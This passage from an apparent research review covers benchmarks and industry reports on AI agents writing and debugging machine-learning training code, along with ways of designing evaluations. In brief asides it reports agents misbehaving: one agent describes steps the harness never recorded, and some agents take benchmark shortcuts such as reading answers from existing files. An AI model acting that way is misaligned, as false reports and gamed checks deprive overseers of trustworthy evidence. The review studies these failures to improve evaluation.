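| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
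| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |

Repair used much less text than fresh attempts for the three larger models, but the success rates differed by only a few problems out of 164. The fresh attempts also used a setting that makes a model's output more varied, so the error messages may not explain the whole difference.

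Very small models can still do better by starting again than by trying to fix a failed program. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. Starting again worked best for the two smaller models, and no method was clearly better for the largest. Showing the 3-billion-weight model its own failed program without informative feedback lowered its success rate by 6.9 percentage points compared with starting again. Adding real feedback made no significant difference at any size.

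How often repair works also depends on the type of error. Across the seven models in Arimbur's main experiment, repair fixed about 77% of errors involving an undefined name and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of cases where the program ran and gave a wrong answer. The first two repairs produced most of the improvement. Later ones sometimes brought back an earlier type of error. On one problem, Llama 4 Maverick's program went from a wrong answer to an undefined name, back to a wrong answer twice, and finally to a program that didn't finish in time.

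A repair can also break code that worked. In the AlphaLab system described earlier, one faulty repair to a shared file crashed several later experiments. Agents increase this risk if they rewrite a whole program to fix one line, because each rewritten part of training code can introduce a silent bug. A complete rewrite can also pass ordinary tests even if the model never found the original bug, so *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures whether a repair is precise and minimal as well as whether the program passes its tests.

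These studies cover small programs and mostly older models, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well an agent such as Opus 5.5 would do on a training system. They also don't show whether such an agent, given the same resources, would do better by repairing its training code or by starting again.

### Bugs planted in machine-learning projects

In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can repair code that trains models. They built 22 working multi-file projects for data-science competitions from MLE-bench. An agent then planted bugs anywhere from data loading to evaluation. Automatic checks kept a set of changes only if it crashed the program or lowered the score by clearly more than the usual variation between runs. The agents under test got the faulty project and a command line, but not the original code or a list of the bugs.

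To count as fully repaired, a program had to reach at least 99% of the original score and still use the parts that had contained bugs. A language model also had to judge that the agent had genuinely fixed every harmful bug.

| Agent's model | Full repair, 1 bug | 5 bugs | 10 bugs | 23–60 bugs | Share of original score, 10 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.5% | 31.8% | 13.6% | 9.1% | 92.2% |
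| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.9% | 27.3% | 31.8% | 0% | 86.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 77.3% | 18.2% | 0% | 0% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.3% | 13.6% | 13.6% | 4.5% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on repairs | 72.7% | 22.7% | 18.2% | 0% | 81.1% |

One project is worth 4.5 percentage points, so Sonnet 5.5's lead over Opus 5.5 with ten bugs is seven projects against three.

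Agents should fully repair fewer projects as bugs are added, even if they are equally good at fixing each bug. If Opus 5.5 had fixed each bug independently at its single-bug success rate of 95.5%, it would have fully repaired about 79% of the five-bug projects and 63% of the ten-bug projects. But its results on those projects imply a rate of only about 80% per bug.

One likely reason is that the score stops being a useful guide once the worst bugs are gone. With ten bugs, Opus 5.5 recovered 92.2% of the original score on average but often left some of the bugs in place. A faulty program may already get much of the original score, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the damage was repaired. An agent can also compensate for a bug by improving something else. On the single-bug projects, Opus 5.5's programs beat 57% of human competitors on average, compared with 49% for the original bug-free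 programs. Someone who only needs a good score might accept the remaining bugs, but they could matter when the code runs on other data.

Wu and colleagues found that a bug's visibility matters most for how hard it is to repair. Agents also had more trouble with the most realistic-looking bugs. These were often plausible but poor choices, such as discarding too many examples of one class, and some came with a comment justifying the change. An expert judged 27 of 30 sampled bugs plausible in real machine-learning code. Some poor modelling choices are arguably not bugs, so the strict repair rate may understate how well agents debug in the ordinary sense.

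The benchmark makes the first step easier than it is in practice, because an agent asked to debug a project doesn't have to discover that something is wrong. The bugs also came from another agent, whereas an agent debugging its own program has to question the reasoning behind its own choices.

Training on repair tasks helped the small Qwen model a great deal. It also raised the model's success rate on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, from 24% to 33%. The training carried over less well to writing machine-learning programs from scratch, where the results were mixed.

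An agent can find a bug and still fail to recognize that its fix is correct. *Bench the Weights* (2026) planted 42 bugs in the weights of neural networks and asked agents to reverse them without retraining. Most agents found the bugs, and most of the failures came afterwards, when an agent undid a correct edit because the score had not yet changed. The same could happen in training code with two bugs, if fixing one has no visible effect until the other is fixed.

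### How much better feedback helps

An agent may fail to repair a program because it doesn't know what is wrong or because it can't write the correction. *RECODE-H* (Miao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) varied the feedback to separate these two causes. Models had to implement part of a published paper's method in the paper's existing codebase, with up to ten rounds of feedback on each task. There were 102 tasks, mostly from machine learning research. The tests ran the model's code and the original code with the same random seed and compared the results, so they could catch calculation errors that didn't cause a crash.

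| Feedback after a failed attempt | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of failure and the log | 29.4% | 10.8% |
| Also a short description of the error | 45.1% | 26.5% |
| Also an explanation of the cause | 55.9% | 43.1% |
| Also instructions for the correction | 63.7% | 49.0% |
| Also the correct code | 71.6% | 70.6% |

GPT-5 gained 26.5 points from being told what was wrong and why, and another 15.7 from being told how to correct it, so diagnosis was its larger problem. DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 21.6 points from the correct code alone, more than GPT-5 gained from the last two kinds of feedback together. Even with the correct code, both models failed more than a quarter of the tasks, so they also had trouble fitting it into the project.

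A language model with access to the original code wrote the feedback, so even a short description could contain information that an ordinary log would not. An agent writing a new training method would not get such feedback. The models are also from 2025, and newer ones may need less help, though the types of error they make may change more slowly. Only 11% of GPT-5's errors were basic coding mistakes, while 34% came from misunderstanding the paper or the instructions and 50% from missing knowledge or context.

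More information doesn't always help agents find bugs. *DDBench* (2026) tested agents on 60 past bugs from systems that run on several machines, with and without additional logs and notes. Even accurate information could lead a strong model to the wrong part of the system when the symptom appeared far from the cause. The same can happen in large training runs, because a fault on one processor may show up only as a delay on the others.

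OpenAI-Proof Q&A, which OpenAI introduced in its 2025 system cards, uses 20 research and engineering problems that each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. The model gets the code and records from the original runs and has to explain, for example, an odd training metric or an unexpected drop in performance. The test mainly measures whether the model can find the fault, since it doesn't have to produce a working fix. The problems are internal to OpenAI, so outside researchers can't judge how closely they resemble other training work.

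### Checks that don't rely on the agent's judgement

An agent's own report is weak evidence that it verified a repair. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) examines 255 bug reports about agent software in which a model's response led to a failure. In 108 of them, nothing alerted the user to the error. In one case, an agent described starting a program, opening the browser's developer tools and inspecting a network request, but the harness had recorded none of these steps. Bug reports don't show how often this happens, but comparing an agent's account with the harness's log would reveal such a case.

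The checks should also be independent of the code they test. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training software before teams use it to train newly released models. Agents choose which checks to run, look for the causes of failures and propose changes. Fixed rules determine whether a check passes, and a human reviewer approves the plan and confirms each problem.

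In one simple check, Plumbline fills every weight with an invalid value before loading a checkpoint, so any weight the program fails to load is easy to spot. Another is to train for one step at a learning rate of zero and export the model, which must be identical to the original.

A more demanding check runs the same training step in an independent implementation and compares the gradients:

$$s = \frac{\lVert g-g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

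$g$ is the gradient from the code under test, $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference gradient, and $s$ is the relative difference between them. The check fails if $s$ is more than four times the normal noise, which is the larger of the variation between repeated runs and the effect of low-precision arithmetic. The threshold worked by a small margin, since $s$ was at most 3.44 times the noise in runs without a known fault and at least 4.35 times the noise when a step failed because of a known fault.

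Plumbline found 61 problems in three training frameworks and five models. Of these, 32 were silent. 29 of the silent problems were first found by comparison with a reference, and only one by monitoring whole training runs. At least 16 were in runs that passed this monitoring. In one case, the software loaded some of a model's weight matrices with their rows and columns swapped, which caused no shape error because the matrices were square. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 but then fell, and the run passed.

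The same checks helped agents locate faults. When a job on eight machines ran out of memory, the agent reproduced the error on one machine in about three minutes and traced it to a single operation. In 50 of the 61 cases, the diagnosis identified the responsible code.

Wen and colleagues didn't test the same agents without Plumbline, so it isn't clear how many of the problems the agents would have found on their own. The agents found four, two of them silent, while preparing the checks, mostly by reading the code. The problems were in existing frameworks, so the study doesn't measure how well agents repair code they have just written.

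The gradient comparison needs a trusted second implementation. There wasn't a suitable one for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so Plumbline reached no conclusion about that model's layers. An agent that invents a training method also lacks a second implementation, but it can still recompute the loss at higher precision, test whether saving and loading preserve the weights, and add a known bug to see whether its checks catch it.

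## What happens in companies and AI laboratories?

Companies use agents to write training code for their own products, but they tend to surround the agent with fixed software and have engineers approve its work. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at LinkedIn. AI laboratories have published figures on how much research work agents complete, but most of these figures don't separate training code from other work.

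### Agent-written models at LinkedIn

LinkedIn uses machine-learning models for tasks such as ranking content, classifying job postings and recommending connections. The company is moving many of these models to PyTorch from TensorFlow (a similar library from Google) and XGBoost (which builds models out of decision trees instead of neural networks). For each move, someone has to rewrite the model, connect it to LinkedIn's training platform, and show that it predicts about as well as the old one. Since May 2026, LinkedIn has used a system called AutoTorch for this.

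In AutoTorch, a coding agent writes the model, the training program, and the code that loads and transforms the data and evaluates the result. This code has to call the interfaces that LinkedIn's platform provides for data loading, training and evaluation, so the work is close to level 4 on the scale above, with that platform in place of a public library. When the agent migrates a model from TensorFlow, it also gets the old model, so people have already made most of the decisions about what the new one should learn.

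**Stage 1** runs on one processor with a sample of the data. For a TensorFlow model, the agent rebuilds the network in PyTorch and copies the weights across. If some weights don't fit, it briefly trains the new model to imitate the old one's predictions. Automatic checks then score the conversion:

$$S = 0.35\,P_{\text{io}} + 0.20\,P_{\text{task}} + 0.15\,T + 0.15\,C + 0.15\,H$$

Each part runs from 0 to 100. $P_{\text{io}}$ measures how closely the two models' predictions agree on the same inputs, and $P_{\text{task}}$ measures how closely the models agree on the main quality measure. $T$ is trainability, $C$ is code style, and $H$ is how similar the two networks are in structure. If a check fails, the agent gets the scores and the evidence, repairs the code and tries again. A conversion counts as a close match if $S$ is at least 90 and the code passes mandatory checks on trainability and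 platform use.

The threshold of 90 is less strict than it sounds, because a conversion with full marks on everything else would pass with a $P_{\text{io}}$ of only 72. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested how well the score predicts the results of full training.

An XGBoost model has no weights that a neural network could use, so the agent has to build a new network and train it on labelled data, using the old model only as a quality target. This requires more decisions from the agent. In one case, the agent replaced a job-posting classifier and changed the loss function, and the new model matched the old one on the accuracy measure.

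**An engineer then reviews the code.** The agent submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before accepting it. Full-scale training can't begin until an engineer approves, and a conversion that scores below 90 needs explicit permission.

**Stage 2** uses several processors and the full dataset. The agent builds a training pipeline for the approved model and repairs it until it runs. It may start from the copied weights for a quick indication of quality, but the final model trains from scratch. One reason is that LinkedIn's TensorFlow and PyTorch systems convert text into numbers differently, so a copied weight could be attached to the wrong word. The company's standard evaluation software then evaluates the final model.

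### The trainability probe

AutoTorch trains a model for 30 steps with a batch size of 256 before anyone commits several processors to it. This trainability probe checks that gradients flow through the network, the loss falls, and the outputs stay within a sensible numerical range. It also checks whether the model gives nearly the same output for every input, and whether the loss is unusually low at the start, which can mean that the answer has leaked into the inputs. A model gets full credit on the loss check if its loss falls by 5%, and can still pass with a smaller fall.

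The probe takes little compute and would catch several of the faults described earlier, such as an optimizer that still refers to weights the program has replaced. But faulty code can also pass. The swapped weight matrices that Amazon's Plumbline found would probably have passed, because the loss still fell. A learning rate that stays at its starting value could pass too, since 30 steps are too few to reveal it.

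Comparing predictions is a stronger test for TensorFlow migrations because the old model serves as a reference. Swapped matrices would immediately change the predictions. However, this comparison tests what the network computes from given weights, so it can't find a fault in how the program updates them. An XGBoost replacement or a new model has no such reference, and its real test comes after full training.

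### How often AutoTorch succeeded

Ray and colleagues report that AutoTorch wrote the code and completed full-scale training in 92 of 115 runs (80%). Of those 92 runs, 77 produced models that met the quality requirements (84% of completed runs and 67% of all runs). The other 15 completed runs didn't necessarily produce bad models, because a converted TensorFlow model also had to reach the required conversion score.

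| Step | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of writing, checking and repair in Stage 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Setup and first round | 2.5 hours | 15 hours |
| Each later round | 46 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| All of Stage 1 | 6.3 hours | 32 hours |
| Successful full-scale training job | 33 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| Start to exported model, including review | 2.4 days | 5.8 days |

The agents rarely got everything right on the first try. The longest case took 17 rounds. Later rounds were much quicker than the first, so repairing a draft made more sense than starting again, unless a repair was much less likely to work than a new draft.

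Engineers reviewed the code before full training, and some models needed manual fixes, which took about two engineer-days, so the 67% isn't a rate of unaided success. The figures don't include how often engineers overruled the checks. A failed run could still be useful, because engineers can reuse its code. The 115 runs may include several attempts at the same model, so the 67% can't be read as the share of models that LinkedIn migrated.

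Engineering teams estimate that a migration takes about two weeks with the agents and about eight weeks without them, from the start of a project to a pipeline of comparable quality. These estimates are of elapsed time rather than hours engineers worked, and nobody migrated the same models both ways to compare.

Ray and colleagues also measured quality only on stored data, where the new models typically came within 1–5% of the old ones. They note that a model can behave differently once people respond to its recommendations. AutoTorch is still good evidence that agents can write training code that runs on a company's real systems, but much weaker evidence that they could do so without a platform, an existing model to match, or an engineer to approve the code.

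### Improving models that already work

LinkedIn's other system, AutoResearch, starts from a working training pipeline and tries to improve the model. (It shares no code with Karpathy's autoresearch.) The agent may change the architecture or the training settings, so this is level 3. Engineers can suggest directions or rule out changes, but otherwise the agent makes its own plan after reading the code and earlier results.

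In each round, the agent typically tests four changes in parallel, all starting from the same version of the model. A separate program waits for all four results and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. This program also tracks the history and the time, so the search doesn't depend on the agent remembering what it has tried. A search usually lasts 48 to 72 hours. At the end, the system compares the winner with the original model on data not used in the search.

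AutoResearch improved 28 of 100 pipelines by this test. The final comparison on fresh data is a good safeguard against picking a lucky variant, but the count includes gains of any size. A final model that is no better than the original will still beat it on fresh data about half the time, so a few of the 28 could be due to chance.

Ray and colleagues selected the published examples, which are mostly changes to the architecture and settings. For one small classifier, the agent widened two layers from 24 and 12 units to 64 and 32, which improved its main metric by 1.2%. For a system that recommends connections, it ran 49 trials and raised the share of correct connections among the top 1,000 suggestions by 9.3%. The improved version combined techniques that a skilled engineer would recognise: one wider layer, data from more of each member's network, and an average of four passes through the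 model for each prediction.

### Unaided tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, covers a much wider range of work. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

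OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. For example, suppose agents finish 60% of the tasks that suit them and 10% of the rest. If the share of suitable tasks rose from 26% to 72%, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% with no change in ability. A shift that large in seven months seems unlikely, and other evidence shows that models improved over the same period, but a smaller shift could explain part of the rise.

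Between 1 August and 18 October, agents at one company succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and in 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve their answers. This gap is consistent with the idea that agents are better at overseeing a system than at writing one.

It doesn't prove that idea, for several reasons:

- Serving code isn't training code. A reinforcement-learning program does need similar software to generate attempts, but a fine-tuning program doesn't.
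- The serving tasks may simply have been longer or harder. A fair comparison would match the two groups for length, and ideally for how much code the agent had to understand.
- Monitoring may be easier to get right by default. If 75% of training runs have no fault, an agent that always reports a healthy run will be right 75% of the time.
- Researchers chose the tasks. They may hand over routine monitoring but keep the easy serving work for themselves, or give agents only the serving problems that they found tedious.

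OpenAI measures success without intervention, so the 75% of serving tasks that did not meet this standard include any that an agent finished after one correction. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) nevertheless describes that 75% as failures and interprets the gap as a weakness in core software engineering.

### How much people helped

An earlier report from September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. An intervention might be a single hint or a correction that saved the project, so the figure doesn't show how much of the work people did.

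An AI classifier judged whether the tasks in the September report had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. This could raise or lower the reported success rate. If 30 tasks out of 100 clearly succeeded, 30 clearly failed and 40 were uncertain, the reported rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be from 30% to 70%. OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, so the two reports' results should not be combined in one calculation.

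The September report also sorted the agents' output by type of work. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August the agents were producing more of every type, notably technical help and monitoring of runs, while high-level planning remained a tiny share. So OpenAI's researchers use agents to write code and to monitor runs, though the volume of text is weak evidence of its quality.

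Informal evidence from OpenAI suggests that agents now solve many of the infrastructure problems that researchers used to take to colleagues. Several teams there used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This evidence probably doesn't cover silent bugs, since researchers wouldn't have gone to office hours about a bug they hadn't noticed.

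In interviews for the November report, OpenAI staff still criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped produce key insights about pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, agents have contributed to how a leading model learns as well as to running its training.

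Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published figures on how much of their work AI does, but the figures measure different things. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

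| Company | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated tasks of two to four hours that agents finished unaided | 46% |
| Anthropic | Research and development work that Claude led under supervision | 26% |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that needed no human to steer or contribute | about 12% |

These numbers can't be used to rank the companies. OpenAI counted only tasks that researchers had chosen to delegate, while Anthropic's figure covers all its research and development work, weighted by the time people would need to do it. Anthropic also counted Claude as leading if it completed most of a task from a broad prompt, even with a person supervising. Its figure relied partly on Claude's own ratings. Google DeepMind could count either one sentence of direction or a day of joint programming as human steering.

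The Google DeepMind figure illustrates a problem with judging authorship by who typed the code, though. An agent can type most of the code while people still decide what it should do. If authorship depends on who decided what a model learns, as proposed earlier, the share of code that AI wrote would overstate the agents' role.

Google DeepMind's October report also found no significant speed-up in the company's progress from AI. A month later, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, the company attributed Gemini's advances to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors. Agents already controlled part of the computing resources used to develop the next Gemini models. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, but agents that allocate computing power and run experiments could speed up research even if people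 still direct most changes to the code.

### METR's tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives agents tasks that people have also attempted, which removes the problem of researchers choosing what to delegate. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

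$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time. If $h$ is ten hours and $\beta$ is 1, the agent completes 91% of tasks that take a person one hour and 9% of tasks that take 100 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest tests of public models in November. The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones than the original set, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In the original results, the time horizon doubled every four months. The update found that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models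 remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

METR's time horizons are hard to compare with OpenAI's 46%, because the tasks are very different. METR's checkable tasks have a clear goal and an answer that a program can verify. A researcher's request may be vague, depend on years of internal code, or have no agreed test of success. OpenAI also doesn't count a task as unaided if anyone stepped in. Agents may therefore do much better on a training benchmark with a fixed score than in a laboratory where someone must first decide how to measure success.

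In one judgment task that Newsroom America describes, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task involves training code, but an agent that writes its own training program has to decide how to test it, and designing a good test may be harder than writing the program.

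METR has also tried to measure AI's overall effect on a laboratory. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other laboratories' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also can't show whether the faster pace came from agents writing new training methods or from agents running many more experiments with existing code.

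Direct evidence on training code is scarcer. In July, METR (2026) pointed out that few benchmarks test whether agents can optimise training algorithms, and that most of those lack a good human comparison. In its own preliminary runs, agents tried to improve the training of NanoGPT but had achieved little after METR had spent more than $10,000.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment from late November in which METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, much the same goal as in A-Train. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

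Because of the random assignment, the newer model is the most likely reason for the difference. But every participant worked with an AI model, so the pilot doesn't measure the gain over working without one or separate the agent's contribution from the person's. The participants also started with a working script and could measure its running time after every change, two advantages that a team writing a new training method doesn't have.

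## How should an evaluation tell the two abilities apart?

Suppose an agent attempts 100 training tasks. It succeeds on 80 when it has a working script for each task, and on 50 when it has to write the code itself. The second score combines writing and debugging. The agent's first program might work on 30 tasks, for example, and it might then repair 20 of the 70 programs that failed. Another agent could also succeed on 50 tasks by getting all 50 right the first time and repairing none of its failures.

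If $f$ is the share of tasks on which the first program works, and $r$ is the share of the remaining tasks that the agent rescues by repair, the success rate is

$$S = f + (1-f)\,r$$

Three very different agents can have the same $S$:

| Agent | First program works ($f$) | Rescued by repair | Repair rate ($r$) | Success without a script ($S$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 20% | 29% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
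| C | 10% | 40% | 44% | 50% |

If one training run used up the whole budget, leaving no time for repairs, A would succeed on 30% of tasks, B on 50% and C on 10%.

To measure $f$, an evaluator has to decide what counts as the first program, because agents usually test small pieces of code before a real run. The evaluator can save and score the first program the agent launches on the full dataset, even if the agent later replaces it. The evaluator also needs the comparison with fresh attempts described earlier, because some apparent repairs may only be second tries.

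### What the agent gets and what it submits

The starter code largely determines which ability a test can measure, but even an agent given an empty folder may not have to write the training code itself. If a library such as TRL is installed, the agent can call a finished training loop, and if it has internet access, it can download a complete script. An evaluator who wants to test whether an agent can write training code should therefore state which libraries and websites the agent can use.

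The evaluator also has to choose what the agent may edit. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave agents a working XGBoost script that predicts whether a flight will leave late, and let them change anything in it, subject to certain rules about the data. In two of 156 runs with one AI model, the agent returned the script unchanged. A test that counted every working model as a success would have credited the agent in those two runs for work done by the people who wrote the script.

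The agent can submit predictions, trained weights or source code. Predictions are the easiest to score. In *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026), a test on four data-science competitions, the harness checks the format of the agent's prediction file and scores it against labels hidden from the agent. The agent can use any method, but the score doesn't show which program produced the predictions or whether that program would run again. PostTrainBench takes weights, which show that a trained model exists but not who trained it.

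Source code is the best evidence of authorship if the evaluator runs it from the start in a fresh environment, as AI4AI-Bench does. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also rerun the delivered code. In the runs they checked, retraining reproduced the original score to within about 0.0002, but four of the 156 programs failed during scoring. A clean rerun can also expose fixes that are missing from the program. In the Gemma run described earlier, the agent downloaded a missing settings file, apparently in a separate command, so rerunning its `train.py` alone would probably have produced a model that didn't load. The drawback is that the evaluator has to pay for every training run again.

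The baseline should be the original script, ideally after some ordinary tuning, run on the same hardware and with the same time limit as the agent's version. Otherwise an agent can appear to have written better code when it has only trained for longer, as could happen on AI4AI-Bench's Sokoban task. The instructions should also stay the same. TML-bench has time limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes, but the 20-minute version also has different instructions, which focus on XGBoost. Pinchuk acknowledges that the results therefore reflect both changes.

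The time limit can also favour one ability. An agent with a finished script can start training within minutes, while an agent without one has to spend part of its time writing code. A short limit therefore makes the script look more valuable than a long limit would. AutoResearchExam, a benchmark of 29 research tasks from the company Bespoke Labs, tracks the hidden test score over 24 hours instead of only at the end, and the ranking of agents changes with the time window.

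Finally, the harness should save every version of the program, every command with its output, and the time of each. These records are needed to calculate $f$ and $r$ and to classify the edits, as Chi and colleagues did. The agent's own account can't replace them. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, asked five agents after each task how confident they were. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

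### The same task with a script, a broken script and no script

A paired test would give the agent each task in three versions, in separate sessions, with the same data, machine, harness and time limit. The first version has a working script, the second has the same script with a planted bug, and the third has no script. The pass mark should be a score that the working script reaches when run properly and that the broken script can't reach until the bug is fixed.

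In the first two versions, the agent should get the same instructions, including a warning that the script may contain errors, so that it has to find out for itself whether anything is wrong. The working script then also tests for false alarms, because an agent that "repairs" correct code may break it.

| Comparison | What it mainly measures | What else could explain the difference |
|---|---|---|
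| Working script and broken script | Finding and fixing someone else's bug | How visible the bug is; the agent may discard the script and write its own |
| Working script and no script | The cost of having to write the program | Less time for training; no guidance on method, settings or data format |
| Broken script and no script | Whether a faulty script is better than none | The correct parts of the script are useful, but the faulty part can mislead |

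Suppose agent A scores 80% with the working script, 70% with the broken one and 50% with no script. It can usually fix a bug in an otherwise sound program, but finds it harder to write the whole program. If it scored 45% with the broken script instead, it would be doing worse than with no script, perhaps because it relied on the faulty code for too long.

The 30-point gap between scores with a working script and with no script is the hardest to interpret, because a script contains many decisions, such as which loss to use and how long to train. An agent without a script has to make those decisions as well as write the code. A fourth version could separate these two tasks by giving the agent a written description of the method and settings but no code. If agent A scored 65% with the description, about half the gap would come from not knowing which method and settings to use, and half from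 having to write the code.

The planted bug doesn't measure whether the agent can repair its own mistakes, because someone else made the mistake. To measure self-repair, the evaluator needs the log from the version without a script. It would also help to give the agent's failed first programs to a new session of the same agent. If the new session repairs more of them than the original session did, the agent's memory of its own reasoning was probably making repair harder.

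It also matters whether the agent succeeds on the same tasks with and without the script. Agent A could succeed on 50 tasks either way and on 30 more only with the script. But the same totals would result if it succeeded on 35 tasks either way, 45 only with the script and 15 only without it. In the second case the script did harm on 15 tasks, which the totals would hide. If $b$ tasks succeed only with the script and $c$ only without it, out of $n$, the standard error of the difference is

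$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This gives 4.6 percentage points in the first case and 7.1 in the second, so a 30-point gap would be clear in both.

### Benchmarks that vary the help

Some earlier benchmarks gave agents the same task with different amounts of help. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked agents to reproduce results from 90 scientific papers whose code was known to run, 45 of them reserved for testing. On the Easy level, the agent gets the output of a successful run and only has to find the right number or figure. On Medium, it gets instructions and a Dockerfile, which specifies how to install the required software. On Hard, it gets the code and a README file, and has to install everything and work out which command to run.

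GPT-4o, in a harness adapted to the benchmark, solved 60.0% of the Easy tasks, 57.8% of the Medium tasks and 21.5% of the Hard ones. The papers and questions were the same on all three levels, and the harness's advice differed only slightly, so the 36-point drop from Medium to Hard comes mostly from the difficulty of installing software and finding the right command. Agents often kept trying to install the same library until they reached their cost limit.

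All three levels use code that people wrote, so even the Hard level mainly tests whether an agent can run a program, with some repairs. Agents have since become very good at this. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from December 2025, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% on the Hard level, and 95% after the benchmark's developers corrected grading errors and removed a task that had become impossible.

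Nadgir and colleagues then examined the agents' logs and found 15 tasks with errors and 20 with shortcuts. For example, an agent could read the answer from an existing file without running the code. These shortcuts had been hard to notice while agents were too weak to use them. The corrected version had 39 tasks and was still too easy for the best agents. Several scored 97% or more, so the test did little to distinguish them.

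The logs also showed how agents repaired code, which the scores did not. When an agent found the cause of a problem and fixed it directly, it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% when it abandoned the original code and wrote its own. The gap was almost the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches. Rewriting isn't necessarily a bad strategy, since agents may have done it mainly when a direct fix had already failed. But two agents could get the same score in these different ways, and only the one that wrote its own code would have shown much ability to write a program.

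The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark (2025) tests something closer to writing training code. It uses records from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The agent gets the script behind one record and has to reproduce the improvement that led to the next, with or without hints that range from pseudocode to text resembling a short paper. According to Rank and colleagues, the best agents recovered only 46% of the human speedup even with hints. Because the hints described the improvement, this result suggests that agents of that time had trouble turning a known idea into working code.

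The 46% is probably out of date, judging by the best agents' results in Singularity-Bench's pre-training task. But that task let them choose any improvements, so it doesn't measure how well they would implement a particular one.

### Keeping the programmer fixed

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) assigns the two kinds of work to different models. The model under test, called the Researcher, decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, but can't write or run experiment code. A second model, the Coder, turns the Researcher's descriptions into programs, runs them and reports back. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences between Researchers should come from their choice of experiments, not their programming.

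The benchmark has eight tasks, including pre-training and fine-tuning language models, each with a budget of 40 hours on an H100. At least two human experts attempted each task with the same Coder and the same budget, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is a compute multiplier:

$$m = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

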